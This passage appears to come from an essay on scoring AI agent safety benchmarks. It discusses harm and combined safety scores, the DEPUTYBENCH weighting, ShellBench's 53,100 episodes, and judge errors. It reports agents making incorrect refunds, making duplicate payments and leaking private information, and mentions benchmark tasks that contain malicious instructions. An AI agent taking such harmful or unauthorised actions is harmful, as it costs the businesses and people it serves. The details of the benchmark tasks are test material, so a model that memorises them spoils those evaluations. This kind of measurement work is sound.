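safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Higher is better for all three. Here are four possible records over 100 tasks, where mild means low severity and grave means high:

| Tasks with violations | Compliance | Harm score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mild, 1 grave | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.9675 |
| 1 grave | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 4 mild | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
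| 10 mild | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.975 |

Fixing the nine mild violations in the first row produces the second row. Nothing has got worse, but the harm score falls from 0.675 to 0 because it is calculated only over tasks with violations, and only the grave one remains. A developer could also raise the score by adding mild violations. The score describes how bad a typical violation is, so it means little without the number of violations.

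The combined score avoids this problem and rises from 0.9675 to 0.99. But it counts one grave violation the same as four mild ones, so an agent with one grave violation scores higher than an agent with ten mild ones. That ranking is hard to defend if the mild violations are forgotten confirmations and the grave one is a deleted database.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they regard violations as "inherently a *tail phenomenon*", which an average would obscure. A quick calculation supports them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the three parts of the overall score. If safety were a fourth part with equal weight, the agent would score 0.85 with no violations and 0.8475 with one grave violation in every hundred tasks.

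The same objection applies to the safety score, which is also an average over tasks. The paper describes any deterioration in safety as breaching a hard constraint. But a shop that required a safety score of at least 0.98 would accept the agent with one grave violation and reject the one with ten mild ones. The shop would do better to limit grave violations directly, for example to 1 in 2,000 refunds.

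The published counts by severity for the τ-bench airline tasks are more useful for estimating rates of severe failures. Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports that violation rates are falling but some high-severity violations remain. Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common violations. The sample is small for judging rare failures, because each model attempted 26 tasks five times. A model with no high-severity violations in 130 episodes could still have a true rate of 2.3%, or about 11% if the risk depends on the task rather than the attempt.

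*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for agents in companies, includes a supplementary score that weighs harm against unfinished work:

score = 1 − (5h + r) / 6

Here *h* is one minus the agent's safety score and *r* is one minus its completion score, so a point of harm lowers the combined score as much as five points of lost completion. Suppose agent A causes harm in 1% of requests and leaves 30% unfinished, while agent B causes harm in 4% and leaves 10% unfinished. Agent B scores 0.950 and agent A scores 0.942.

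A shop can check whether five is the right weight by comparing what each kind of failure costs it. If an unfinished request costs $5 of staff time and a payment to a stranger costs $500, the weight should be 100. Failures then cost the shop $650 per hundred requests with A and $2,050 with B. A dollar figure is also easier to understand than a score of 0.950, although some harms, such as leaked medical records, are hard to price.

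### What 53,100 runs can show

Even a very large evaluation may not settle how often severe failures occur. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or reconciling freight payments. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, which gave 53,100 episodes after one combination was left out. Some criteria check whether the work is right, and others check whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step, such as revealing private information in a reply.

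Individual safety criteria failed 6.0% of the time, but 15.7% of episodes failed at least one. The same results give other percentages for other questions:

| Question | Arithmetic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an episode fail a safety criterion? | 8,340 / 53,100 | 15.7% |
| How often is an episode fully correct but unsafe? | 2,589 / 53,100 | 4.9% |
| How often is a fully correct episode unsafe? | 2,589 / 26,151 | 9.9% |
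| How often is an unsafe episode otherwise fully correct? | 2,589 / 8,340 | 31.0% |

For someone who checks that the work is correct before using it, the relevant rate is the 9.9% for episodes with correct work. The rate for episodes with incorrect work is 21.3%, so checking removes some of the danger.

None of these percentages measures severity, as Koc and colleagues acknowledge. On the freight task, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 episodes. On another task, 422 of 531 episodes failed a criterion that required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, but an answer also failed if it didn't mention the pickup. Koc and colleagues found that leaving out the relevant subject would also fail an answer on six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the part of the benchmark marked for public release, so the safety score partly measures completeness.

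The Singapore and Korea institutes would exclude a criterion if the agent never took the action that made it relevant. This suits leaks, because an email that the agent never sends can't leak anything, but it would miss harms caused by inaction. For example, a child may be left waiting at school if nobody arranges the pickup.

Omissions also affect comparisons between models. Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth by pass rate but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of episodes, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Among episodes where the agent left files, the gap shrank from 11.1 points to 6.8.

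The judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Human annotators rechecked a sample of verdicts and confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 safety passes but only 10 of its 17 safety fails. If those proportions held across 1,000 safety verdicts, with 60 fails and 940 passes, about 35 of the fails would be real and about 34 of the passes would be wrong, so the judge would miss roughly half of the real failures. This estimate is uncertain because the sample contained only three wrong passes.

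The 53,100 episodes also repeat only 100 tasks, so they provide less evidence about rare dangers than their number suggests. Ten safety criteria accounted for 39% of all criterion failures. If a dangerous situation arises in one request in 1,000, a random set of 100 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including it, however often the agents attempt those tasks.

The tasks weren't a random sample of requests either. They came from common types of request, but *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) explains that most include a complication, such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts or malicious instructions. These complications make the benchmark better at exposing failures, but ordinary requests may contain fewer of them, so the 15.7% is not a forecast for ordinary requests.

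A company can estimate the rate of a rare failure by measuring how often a risky situation arises and how often the agent fails in it, then multiplying the two. Suppose a shop stages 100 refunds in which two customers share a name, and the agent pays the wrong customer in 20 of them. If the shop's records show that this situation arises in one request in 400, the expected failure rate is 0.2 × 1/400, or 1 in 2,000 requests. Without staging, the shop would need about 2,000 ordinary test episodes, on average, to see the failure once. This method only covers situations that someone has thought to stage.
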